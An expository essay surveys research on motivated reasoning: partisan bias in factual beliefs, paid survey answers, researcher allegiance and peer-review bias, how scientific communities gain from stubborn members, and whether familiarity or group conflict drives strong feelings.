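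People who argue for their party because a researcher told them to may just be playing a part, so this is a weak test of what loyalty does in ordinary life. Another of the team's findings better indicates how common the problem is. They asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims that others had rated as politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers to most of them, and basic scientific knowledge predicted people's beliefs more consistently than politics did. People apparently expect much more partisan disagreement about science than there is.

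### Measures that leave the cause open

Experiments like Thaler's measure a group's average bias but can't easily show how biased one person is, which a researcher would need to know to test whether, say, a course in critical thinking helped. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, developed a test of individual bias in Germany. It has 20 true or false claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. Some correct answers suit the left, such as that Arctic summer sea ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does now. Others suit the right, such as that an electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol or diesel one.

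The scoring borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well people can tell a signal from background noise. It gives each person two scores:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

b′ = z(share correct where the answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Someone who accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones has a d′ of 1.68, so they are good at telling true claims from false ones. Someone who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when the correct answer favours the political right, but 50 per cent when it favours the left, has a b′ of 0.84, a lean to the right. A person can have a high d′ and still lean heavily to one side.

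In the larger of two samples (1,359 people), knowledge and education were only weakly related to the size of the lean. People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration (correlation 0.35). Values, measured as attitudes to sustainability, tradition, immigration and similar matters, explained about 44 per cent of the differences in b′, and adding party identification explained only another 2 per cent. This is some evidence that party loyalty isn't the main cause, at least in a country with many parties, where two people can share values and vote differently.

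However, the test doesn't separate motive from prior belief. A Green voter may do better on claims about Arctic ice than on crime figures because she reads more about Arctic ice. A score of zero also doesn't mean that someone is unbiased. In the first sample, people got about 76 per cent of the right-friendly claims about security correct and 52 per cent of the left-friendly ones, which may mean that the right-friendly claims were easier. Stolp and colleagues had also picked claims partly because political orientation predicted who would get them right, so the selection itself created some link between b′ and politics. They describe b′ as an index of behaviour and say that it can't identify the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

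Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, are less cautious about a similar problem. They collected 318,474 opinions written by US federal appeals judges between 1891 and 2013, and trained computer models to predict each judge's party from either the opinion's wording or the earlier cases it cited. They defined motivated reasoning as the models' ability to do this. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average score for wording was always higher, and rose towards 0.8 after 1950. The score for citations was lower but still above chance.

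Lu and Chen argue that differing prior beliefs can't explain this, because courts assign cases more or less at random and the lawyers on each side put the relevant precedents before every judge. Random assignment gives Republican and Democratic judges similar cases on average, but it doesn't give them similar views of the law. A judge who thinks courts should follow the literal words of a statute will write differently and cite different cases from one who thinks courts should ask what the legislature was trying to achieve, even if neither cares which party benefits. Presidents tend to appoint judges who share their view of the law, so a computer could learn to predict party from legal philosophy alone. Lu and Chen also point out that, under the judges' code of conduct, they must not be swayed by partisan interests, but two judges could both obey it and still disagree about how to read a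 statute.

Some of their other results may involve deliberate choices. Judges wrote in a less partisan way when they sat with colleagues from the other party, perhaps because they wanted a colleague's vote. When a seat on the Supreme Court was vacant, judges in the running for it cited more partisan precedents than usual. Lu and Chen suggest this could be strategic. A judge who deliberately picks precedents to impress a president isn't engaging in motivated reasoning in the sense of fooling himself.

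### Paying people to say what they believe

Ordinary people also have reasons to be insincere. When a survey asks a Democrat whether unemployment fell under a Republican president, she may say it rose even though she knows it fell, because the question feels like a chance to criticise him. Researchers call this expressive responding. Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It* quotes a team of political scientists who thought surveys might partly be measuring "the joy of partisan 'cheerleading'".

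In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, and paid some of them for correct answers. Paying for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid some people a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80 per cent.

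Paying people to answer "don't know" should reduce the gap further. Suppose Tom has no idea which of four answers is right, and a correct answer pays £1. Any guess is worth 25p on average, so he loses nothing by picking the one that flatters his side. If "don't know" pays 33p, the flattering guess costs him 8p on average. In Bullock and colleagues' experiment, many people took the money and admitted that they didn't know. Some of the partisan gap in ordinary surveys therefore comes from people who have no firm belief and whose guesses favour their party.

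Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported similar results in the same year. They asked national samples of Americans about economic conditions, such as whether unemployment had risen or fallen. Supporters of the president's party usually describe these conditions more favourably. Offering money for correct answers roughly halved the difference between the two parties' supporters. Simply asking people to be accurate also reduced it, so money may not be essential.

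Khanna and Sood then applied the method to the numeracy experiments. In three studies published in 2018, they gave people a table of figures on a divisive subject and offered some of them a small payment for reporting its conclusion correctly. Payment removed part of the apparent bias, which suggests that some unpaid participants had worked out the unwelcome answer but reported the other one. However, the paid participants became more biased in judging the study's credibility. If Tom were paid to say what the table shows, he might likewise admit that it favours the limit but dismiss the study as rubbish.

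### What a shrinking gap means

Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap between the parties "may be more illusory than real". This follows if the payment only made people more honest, but payment could also make people think harder. In Kunda's terms, payment gives them an accuracy goal, and someone with £1 at stake may search their memory for evidence on both sides before answering. In that case, the unpaid answer was sincere, and the payment changed the belief.

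Suppose 70 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats say that the economy improved under a Republican president, and paying people for correct answers changes the figures to 62 and 50 per cent. The gap falls from 30 points to 12. If people had been giving answers they didn't believe to support their party, and the payment stopped them, the missing 18 points were never real disagreement. But the payment may instead have made them think more carefully, in which case the disagreement was real and will return without the payment. This second possibility matters more for politics, because nobody pays voters to get the facts right.

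A third possibility is that people give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct. Someone who thinks official unemployment figures are fraudulent may still quote them to earn a pound. The smaller gap between the two sides' paid answers would then exaggerate how much they agree.

The timing of the offer could help separate honesty from effort. In the timing experiments Kunda reviewed, telling people they would have to justify themselves helped only if they heard it before the evidence. If researchers gave people a table, took it away and only then offered money for the right answer, the offer couldn't make anyone read the table more carefully. A smaller gap would then point more strongly to insincere answers, although people could still think harder about what they remembered.

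The gap that remains after payment is just as hard to interpret. It may include motivated beliefs, honest differences in what people have read, and some insincere answers from people who value supporting their party more than the money. Thaler's experiment helps separate these explanations because he paid participants for accuracy and removed the effect of their prior beliefs. He argues that insincere answers can't explain his results, because people who wanted to make a political point had already done so in their first guess and had no reason to move further in the same direction. Yet participants who were allowed to guess again were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Someone could still answer insincerely both times, but doing so would lower their chance of the bonus each time.

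## Scholars' attachment to their own theories and schools

The participants in Thaler's experiment risked at most a $10 bonus by favouring their party. Academics can have much more at stake. The economist David Card stopped working on the minimum wage after finding that raising it had little effect on employment. In a 2006 interview, he said one reason was that "it cost me a lot of friends". Javdani and Chang (2023), who quote the interview in *Who said or what said?*, add that some of these friends thought he had betrayed economics.

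Card had only contradicted a view many of his colleagues held. People can lose more by giving up a theory of their own. Suppose Ruth, a psychologist, has spent 25 years developing a treatment for depression. Her reputation rests on it, her grant applications assume it works, and her former students make their living teaching it. If she decides that a cheaper treatment is just as good, she can still think of herself as a scientist, which the essayist Paul Graham considers a fairly safe identity because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular belief. But she can no longer think of herself as the person who found the answer to depression. Her opinion also matters more than Tom's view of the speed limit, because it affects which treatment patients get. A mistake would mostly harm the patients, but Ruth is the one who would lose by admitting it.

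### Trials run by a treatment's supporters

Researcher allegiance is a researcher's attachment to the theory or treatment under test. It can influence a trial before there are any results. A researcher comparing her own treatment with a rival might train her therapists for a week and give the others only a manual. She might also measure success with a questionnaire about the symptoms her treatment targets. Each choice is easy to defend, but both could favour her treatment even if she analyses the data honestly.

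In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues reviewed 29 trials that compared psychotherapies. They found a correlation of 0.85 between which treatment the researchers favoured and which treatment did better. Later estimates are much lower. In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, about the same as the political bias that Ditto's team found in ordinary people.

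The correlation could arise without bias. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis pointed out in 2009 that researchers may favour a treatment because earlier trials showed that it works. Reviewers also often judge allegiance from a paper's introduction, which its authors may have written after seeing the results.

Munder's team tested the first of these explanations in 2012 using 29 comparisons between trauma treatments that seem to work equally well. If allegiance only reflected real differences between treatments, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12 per cent of their variation. The team's earlier analysis had found a stronger link between allegiance and results in trials with weaker methods, which also suggests bias. The evidence is still correlational, since nobody can randomly assign researchers a long-held allegiance to a treatment. Some of the link may also come from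 researchers not publishing trials in which their preferred treatment did worse.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Researchers can also make choices that favour their views when they analyse data someone else has collected. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

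The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Of the estimates from teams that favoured immigration, 5.9 per cent were significantly positive and 2.8 per cent were significantly negative, in the statistical sense. For teams that opposed immigration, the figures were 3.7 and 11.9 per cent. The teams had to decide, for example, which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants living in a country or only each year's arrivals. Five such decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the two kinds of team, after adjustment for the researchers' backgrounds.

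However, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the difference in average estimates was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. This adjustment is now disputed. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) argues that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the blog Stats and Society, explains that each of these teams was the only one in its disciplinary category, so the analysis had nothing to compare it with. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include the four teams, the effect was no longer significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 models they tried.

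Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and nothing to correct. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas noted that their critics had checked more than ten studies and found every one wanting, and suggested that the critics might be biased themselves. (People who check published results may simply pick ones that already look doubtful.)

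A result that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence, whoever is right about the coding. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader of Stats and Society mentioned libertarian friends who favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state.

### Reviewing a rival's paper

For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 peer reviewers for a behaviourist journal to assess an invented study, and 67 did. The study tested whether children lose interest in puzzles after receiving prizes for solving them. Critics of behaviourism said that rewards could have this effect, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Some reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourists, while others saw the same graph with two of the labels swapped, so that it supported the critics.

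On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated identical methods 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they didn't. The average recommendation fell from 3.2 to 1.8, roughly from acceptance with some changes to major revision or rejection. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, so the unwelcome results seem to have hurt the paper more than the welcome ones helped it. Celniker and Ditto found the same pattern when ordinary people rated politically relevant studies.

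The paper also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three. Of the reviewers who liked the results, 25 per cent noticed the mistake, compared with 71 per cent of those who didn't. This looks like the selective effort that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre described.

These percentages come from about a dozen reviewers in each group, and Mahoney inferred their views from the journal they reviewed for. An experienced behaviourist might also have had good reasons to expect the opposite result. As in Celniker's experiments, such reasons could justify looking harder for mistakes, but they would hardly justify rating identical methods lower.

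Reviewers may also simply prefer positive findings. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. They favoured a trial that found a difference between treatments over an otherwise identical one that found none, and they detected more errors in the one that found none. That preference explains Mahoney's result less well, because both of his versions reported a clear difference. The size of the problem is also uncertain. Discover describes a later, preregistered experiment that sent dummy submissions to psychologists, and notes that the few earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects.

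### Agreeing with the right economist

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge a claim by who made it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate 15 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some participants saw no names. The others saw each statement randomly attributed to either a mainstream economist or someone further from the mainstream, such as a Marxist or a scholar from another discipline.

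Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.26 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Yet 82 per cent of participants said people should judge an argument only by its content. Like Cohen's students, they seem to have been largely unaware that labels affected them, or unwilling to admit it.

Removing the name lowered agreement by more, 0.41 points. If hostility to rival schools were the main cause, economists should have agreed more with an anonymous statement than with one from a rival. Much of the effect may therefore come from deference to famous names, including those outside the mainstream. Javdani and Chang accept that authority matters, but argue that ideology also matters. Changing the name had almost eight times as much effect on economists on the far right as on those on the far left, although the difference in the sources' real credibility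 was the same for everyone.

That is decent evidence that the reaction depends on the reader's politics, but not that it is irrational. A free-market economist and a Marxist could reasonably disagree about whether to trust Marx, just as Tom and Maria could about the council. The name attached to a vague sentence can also change what it means. A warning about monopolies probably implies different policies coming from Friedrich Hayek than from Friedrich Engels.

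### Doubting one's own findings in private

Scholars may change their minds more often than their publications suggest. In 2021, Julia Rohrer and colleagues described a project that invited psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer trusted one of their own findings. It received only 13 statements. But in an anonymous survey, almost half of the researchers who responded said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings.

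The survey's volunteers may have been unusually self-critical, but some people who seem unable to see their mistakes have probably seen them and kept quiet. This isn't motivated reasoning, though it can mislead others just as badly.

### Whether science advances one funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are convinced. According to Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. Their paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, examined more ordinary research, using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

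After a star scholar died, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was largest for the most influential papers. The number that ended up in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent.

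Few of the stars held positions that would have let them keep rivals out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars. It also seemed smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions, so some gatekeeping may have continued after the star died, though these comparisons are less certain.

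None of this measures what the stars believed. A professor who clings to a bad theory can do little damage if other people control the money and the journals, while one who is entirely open to persuasion can still frighten off newcomers who expect to lose any argument with her. Rotating editors and grant reviewers would help against gatekeeping, but it wouldn't make scholars less stubborn or famous ones less intimidating.

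The results also fit Planck's account less well than the paper's title suggests. The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young and was small for older ones. The newcomers addressed the subfield's usual questions with newer ideas and generally didn't overturn what the star had found. They published no more in total than before, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

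Research on age itself is also mixed. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that young people in ageing teams and fields come under pressure to adopt older ideas. Pittwire (2026), describing a study of 12.5 million scientists' careers, suggests that earlier findings conflicted because researchers had not distinguished between kinds of creativity. In biomedicine, younger researchers are more likely to build on new ideas, but *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* finds that the papers most likely to do so pair a young first author with a more experienced senior one.

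### Rivals who agree on a test in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a less drastic remedy called adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree design a study together, write down what each theory predicts, and commit to publishing whatever they find. Often a neutral colleague acts as referee or runs the experiment. This makes it harder for researchers whose predictions fail to blame the method afterwards.

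Kahneman tried adversarial collaboration on his own work. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, and for most others it kept rising with income. Kahneman accepted that his earlier conclusion had been too general.

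A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which the theory's supporters locate mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and teams committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

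Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the picture disappeared, but this burst was mostly missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried less detail about the pictures than workspace theory implied.

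Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to its successful predictions about the back of the brain and argued that the electrodes were too sparse to detect the synchronisation. Workspace theorists emphasised the activity that did appear at the front and suggested that people may have paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished. The test also did little to calm the wider dispute. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

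A supporter could reasonably keep her theory after a failed prediction. Suppose she thinks the theory is 90 per cent likely to be true, and the prediction was twice as likely to fail if the theory is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to about 82 per cent. The agreement makes it easier to tell whether she has judged the result fairly. If she accepted before the experiment that the electrodes could detect the synchronisation, she can't dismiss the failure so easily afterwards.

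### What a community gains from stubborn members

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that what is best for a scientific community can differ from what seems best to each member. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease. Theory A has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and theory B has a 20 per cent chance. Each laboratory working on the right theory has an independent 50 per cent chance of proving it.

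| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance that someone finds the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

If every laboratory works on the likelier theory, they will probably all fail if B is right. The best division therefore assigns four of them to B, even though B is probably wrong.

Kitcher pointed out that ambition, like stubbornness, can keep people working on theory B. If the laboratories that prove a theory share the credit equally, each of ten working on theory A can expect 8 per cent of the credit. A laboratory that moves to B alone can expect 10 per cent. A second would gain nothing by following, so in this example only one laboratory moves out of ambition, when four would be best.

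Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using computer simulations. The simulated scientists choose between two methods, try whichever currently seems better, and learn from one another's results. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone may abandon it, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities did better if scientists heard from fewer colleagues or started with stronger opinions, because they kept testing both methods for longer.

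Zollman used the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. If a few stubborn researchers had kept working on the idea in the 1950s, they might have saved patients decades of poor treatment.

Even in these simulations, stubbornness doesn't always help. Scientists with both strong opinions and few contacts often took far too long to agree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sharing less information helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the two methods are almost equally good or few scientists are available to test them.

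The defence also depends on honest evidence. Zollman's stubborn scientists report whatever they find and eventually change their minds if the results keep going against them. If Ruth gives the rival therapists too little training, her trial will mislead everyone else who learns from it. If she rejects her rivals' papers or grant applications, she reduces the variety of research that was supposed to justify her stubbornness.

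Researchers also don't have to believe a theory to work on it. They can think that theory B has only a 20 per cent chance of being right and still decide that someone should test it. Researchers may work harder on a theory they believe, and perhaps few would spend a career on one they thought was probably wrong. That is a reason to fund Ruth's research, but a patient choosing between treatments still needs to know what the current evidence shows.

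## Whether emotional investment follows familiarity

Ruth may be attached to her treatment simply because she is used to it after 25 years, rather than because of her reputation. Bacon allowed for both reasons in *New Organon* (1620), where he wrote that people become attached to particular sciences because they see themselves as the inventors, or because they have worked hardest on them and are most used to them. If habit can attach scholars to a science, it may also explain why people care so much about a party or a cause they have heard about all their lives.

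That thought leads to an argument against trusting strong feelings:

1. People feel most strongly about the questions, groups and causes they have met most often.
2. How often someone meets a thing is a poor guide to whether it is true or important.
3. So the strength of someone's feeling is poor evidence of either.

It is unclear who first made this argument. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides came close in the twelfth century. In *On the Limit of Man's Intellect*, a chapter of his *Guide for the Perplexed*, he repeated an ancient list of things that keep people from the truth (vanity, the difficulty of the subject, and lack of ability) and added habit. He wrote that villagers who rarely get a bath still prefer the village to a palace, and that people likewise defend the opinions they grew up with and avoid opposing ones. His main example was readers who knew the Bible so well, and took it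 so literally, that they thought God had a body. Maimonides supplied the argument's first premise but not quite its conclusion, because he didn't say how much a strong feeling should count as evidence.

### Two gaps in the argument

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because feelings could depend on importance as well as on familiarity. Suppose Maria knows of 200 causes. She hears about 100 of them often and 100 rarely, and half of each hundred are important. Among the familiar causes, she feels strongly about 80 per cent of the important ones and 60 per cent of the rest. Among the unfamiliar causes, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Of the 85 causes she feels strongly about, 59 per cent are important and 82 per cent are ones she hears about often, compared with 50 per cent in each case for all 200 causes. Her strong feelings about a cause are therefore some evidence that it is important,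 but much better evidence that she hears about it often.

Hearing something often can also be informative. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, mention the idea that people repeat the one true account of something more often than any of the many false ones. If everyone in a town keeps talking about crashes, the town may well have a lot of crashes. But the tenth copy of the same newsletter contains no new information. So whether frequency is a good guide depends on why a person keeps hearing something.

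### Three explanations of the same pattern

People could feel most strongly about the topics they encounter most often even if familiarity has no effect on feelings. Maria has heard far more about speed limits than most people, and she cares about them more. Perhaps hearing about them made her care. Perhaps she began to care when a car hit her brother, and then read about them. Or perhaps she joined a cycling campaign to make friends, and the campaign both taught her about speed limits and made her care about them.

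An experiment can separate these explanations by deciding at random how often each person meets a topic.

| Explanation | If people get more exposure at random | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity creates the feeling | They feel more strongly | People should come to care even about topics no group has a view on |
| The feeling makes people seek out the topic | No change | Making people care more should make them read more |
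| Group identity produces both | No change | Drawing attention to a group conflict should affect people even if their exposure stays the same |

All three could be partly true. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students mostly chose to read sources on their own side, which fits the idea that people seek out what they already care about. But that result is about which side they read, not how much, and nobody had assigned their opinions at random.

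### Seeing something more often

The psychologist Robert Zajonc began the experimental work on familiarity in 1968 by showing people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, some many times and others only once or twice. People gave more favourable ratings to what they had seen more often. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect, and thought that people are wary of new things until repeated contact turns out to be harmless.

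Strong feelings can be hostile, so they are not the same as liking. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, measured both. In their first experiment, 100 Americans watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting, in which each item appeared a randomly chosen number of times. They then rated each item, including some that had never appeared. In the table, "extremity" is how far the liking rating is from neutral, in either direction.

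| Times shown | Liking (−3 to 3) | Extremity (0 to 3) | Emotional intensity (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.28 | 1.02 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 3.64 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 3.86 |

These people hadn't sought out the items, and their groups probably had no view on them, so familiarity can strengthen feelings without interest or loyalty. But the effect is small. Even the items people saw nine times got an intensity rating below the middle of the scale, so these feelings were much weaker than the kind that ends a friendship over gun control.

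Mrkva and Van Boven think repetition works mainly by making some things stand out from others. In a later experiment, people who had seen an item nine times liked it more when the other items had appeared less often than when they had appeared more often. The number of appearances by itself had no significant effect. If politics works the same way, a newspaper that mentions immigration nine times a week would affect its readers' feelings about immigration more if it mentioned other issues three times each than if it mentioned them 20 times each.

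The mere-exposure effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found a moderate effect when people saw a mixture of items, but no significant effect when they saw only one. Young (2022), in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*, describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults, which found no effect for faces. *Headlines win elections* (2023) notes that for some materials liking falls with further repetition, especially after 30 or more presentations. The paper's own experiment used 40, but it still reports that exposure to invented news media changed how people voted.

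### Hearing a claim more often

Repetition has a better-documented effect on belief. In a typical experiment, people read a list of obscure statements, then judge the truth of a second list that mixes some of these with new ones. They tend to rate the repeated statements as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

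Group loyalty can't easily explain this effect, because most of the statements are trivia and the effect can even work against a person's own side. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports an example of the latter. Similarly, if Tom saw the cycling campaign's adverts often enough, he might find their claims a little more believable, however much he disliked the campaign.

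How people first process an opinion affects whether repetition makes it seem truer. Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 people, using both facts and opinions. When people had first sorted the statements by topic, repeated opinions later seemed truer to them than new ones. When they had first identified the opinions as opinions, Riesthuis and Woods found no sign of this.

All this supports part of the familiarity argument, since a claim can feel true just because it is familiar. But repetition can make people surer of a claim and also less upset about what it describes. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 Americans five text messages a day for 15 days. The messages contained headlines about companies behaving badly, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals. On day 16, people rated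 eight false headlines they had seen before and eight new ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

People rated the repeated headlines as truer (51.1 against 47.3) but the behaviour in them as slightly less unethical (79.4 against 80.9). They also felt less angry about the behaviour, and the weaker anger accounted for much of the difference in their moral judgements. The differences are tiny, but they fit *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022), in which 3,301 people in seven experiments judged misdeeds less severely after reading the same description several times.

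This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the familiarity argument. Exposure was random, the subject was one that might be expected to make people angry, and more exposure made them calmer. The results don't directly contradict Mrkva and Van Boven's, since an abstract symbol has little emotional force to lose. They suggest that repetition makes dull things slightly more interesting and shocking things slightly less shocking. Neither effect looks like the way someone becomes a campaigner. (A campaign doesn't usually send its members the same sentence 16 times. It finds new outrages and tells them who is to blame.)

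### Learning that a problem affects one's own group

Group membership may create more passion than repetition does. Scientific American's *Why We Rally around Some Social Issues and Not Others* describes a researcher's attempts to show this. Nearly 500 men and women took part in the first experiment. Some of the men learned that American men are twice as likely as women to die in a car crash, and some of the women learned that women are 30 per cent more likely than men to be poor. The facts had to be new to the participants, which ruled out subjects like sexual harassment.

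The information did not make people worry more about the problem, rank it higher or want more public money spent on it. The researcher got the same result with 700 Black, Latino and white participants, and again with LGBT participants. Even people who considered the group central to who they were did not respond to the information.

This result could fit the familiarity argument, because one fact in one survey is very little exposure. The researcher suggests instead that a problem may have to touch a group's core identity, or that people may need a leader, a common enemy, a personal story or a sense that fellow members already care. The researcher told participants that they belonged to the affected group, but not that the group held a position on the problem. Men, for example, have no agreed position on car crashes and aren't expected to be angry about them.

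Drawing attention to a conflict between groups does seem to increase disagreement between them. In *'Us versus Them'*, Schwerter (2026) summarises an experiment he ran with Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini on nearly 13,000 Americans. Participants answered questions about subjects such as immigration, inequality and abortion either before or after thinking about a social group they found threatening. When they thought about the threatening group first, disagreement between groups was 8 to 35 per cent larger, depending on the subject, and even their answers to factual questions changed.

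Familiarity can't explain this, because people in both conditions answered the same questions. A general rise in emotion from thinking about a threat wouldn't explain why people with mixed views, such as those who were left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, responded differently depending on whether they were thinking about an economic or a cultural conflict. However, the experiment measured disagreement rather than strength of feeling, and almost everyone was already familiar with the issues. It shows what a group conflict can add to a well-known issue, but making people care about a new one may take more.

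### Feeling sure of policies one can't explain

Familiarity might also work indirectly, by making people think they understand an issue. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain step by step how the objects worked. They called this initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

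Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied the idea to politics in 2013, using policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After people tried to explain how a policy would work, they rated their own understanding lower and moved towards more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their position didn't have this effect. The result was popular because it suggested an easy way to reduce extremism.

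Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications in 2021, with about 1,050 people in total. Participants again admitted to understanding a policy less well after trying to explain it, but their positions were no more moderate. People overestimate how well they understand policies, but their strong opinions apparently don't depend on the overestimate. If Tom tries and fails to explain how traffic flows at different speeds, he may readily admit it and still oppose the limit as firmly as before.

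### Arithmetic, masks and the Bronze Age

Everyday examples also count against familiarity as the main cause. Almost everyone has seen 7 × 8 = 56 hundreds of times, but few people have strong feelings about it. Maimonides noticed that the disputes he was describing were absent from the exact sciences, and thought this was because proof settles matters there. Graham (2009), in *Keep Your Identity Small*, considers a similar explanation for quarrels about politics and religion, that their questions have no definite answers. He rejects it because people also quarrel about questions that do have one, such as how much a new government policy will cost.

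Masks are the opposite case. At the start of 2020, few Americans outside hospitals had any opinion about them. On 3 April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended face coverings in public, and President Trump said the same day that he didn't expect to wear one. By early June, arguments about masks in shops had already turned violent. That month, 76 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time in the past month.

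Familiarity doesn't by itself explain the fights over masks, because by June people were seeing both masks and hand sanitiser every day, and hand sanitiser started few fights. Dan Kahan has made a similar comparison between the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines, which both protect against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren in the 1990s with little fuss, but proposals to require the HPV vaccine for girls caused a bitter political fight from 2006. Kahan argues that this is because parents heard about hepatitis B from their doctors and about HPV from politicians and partisan news.

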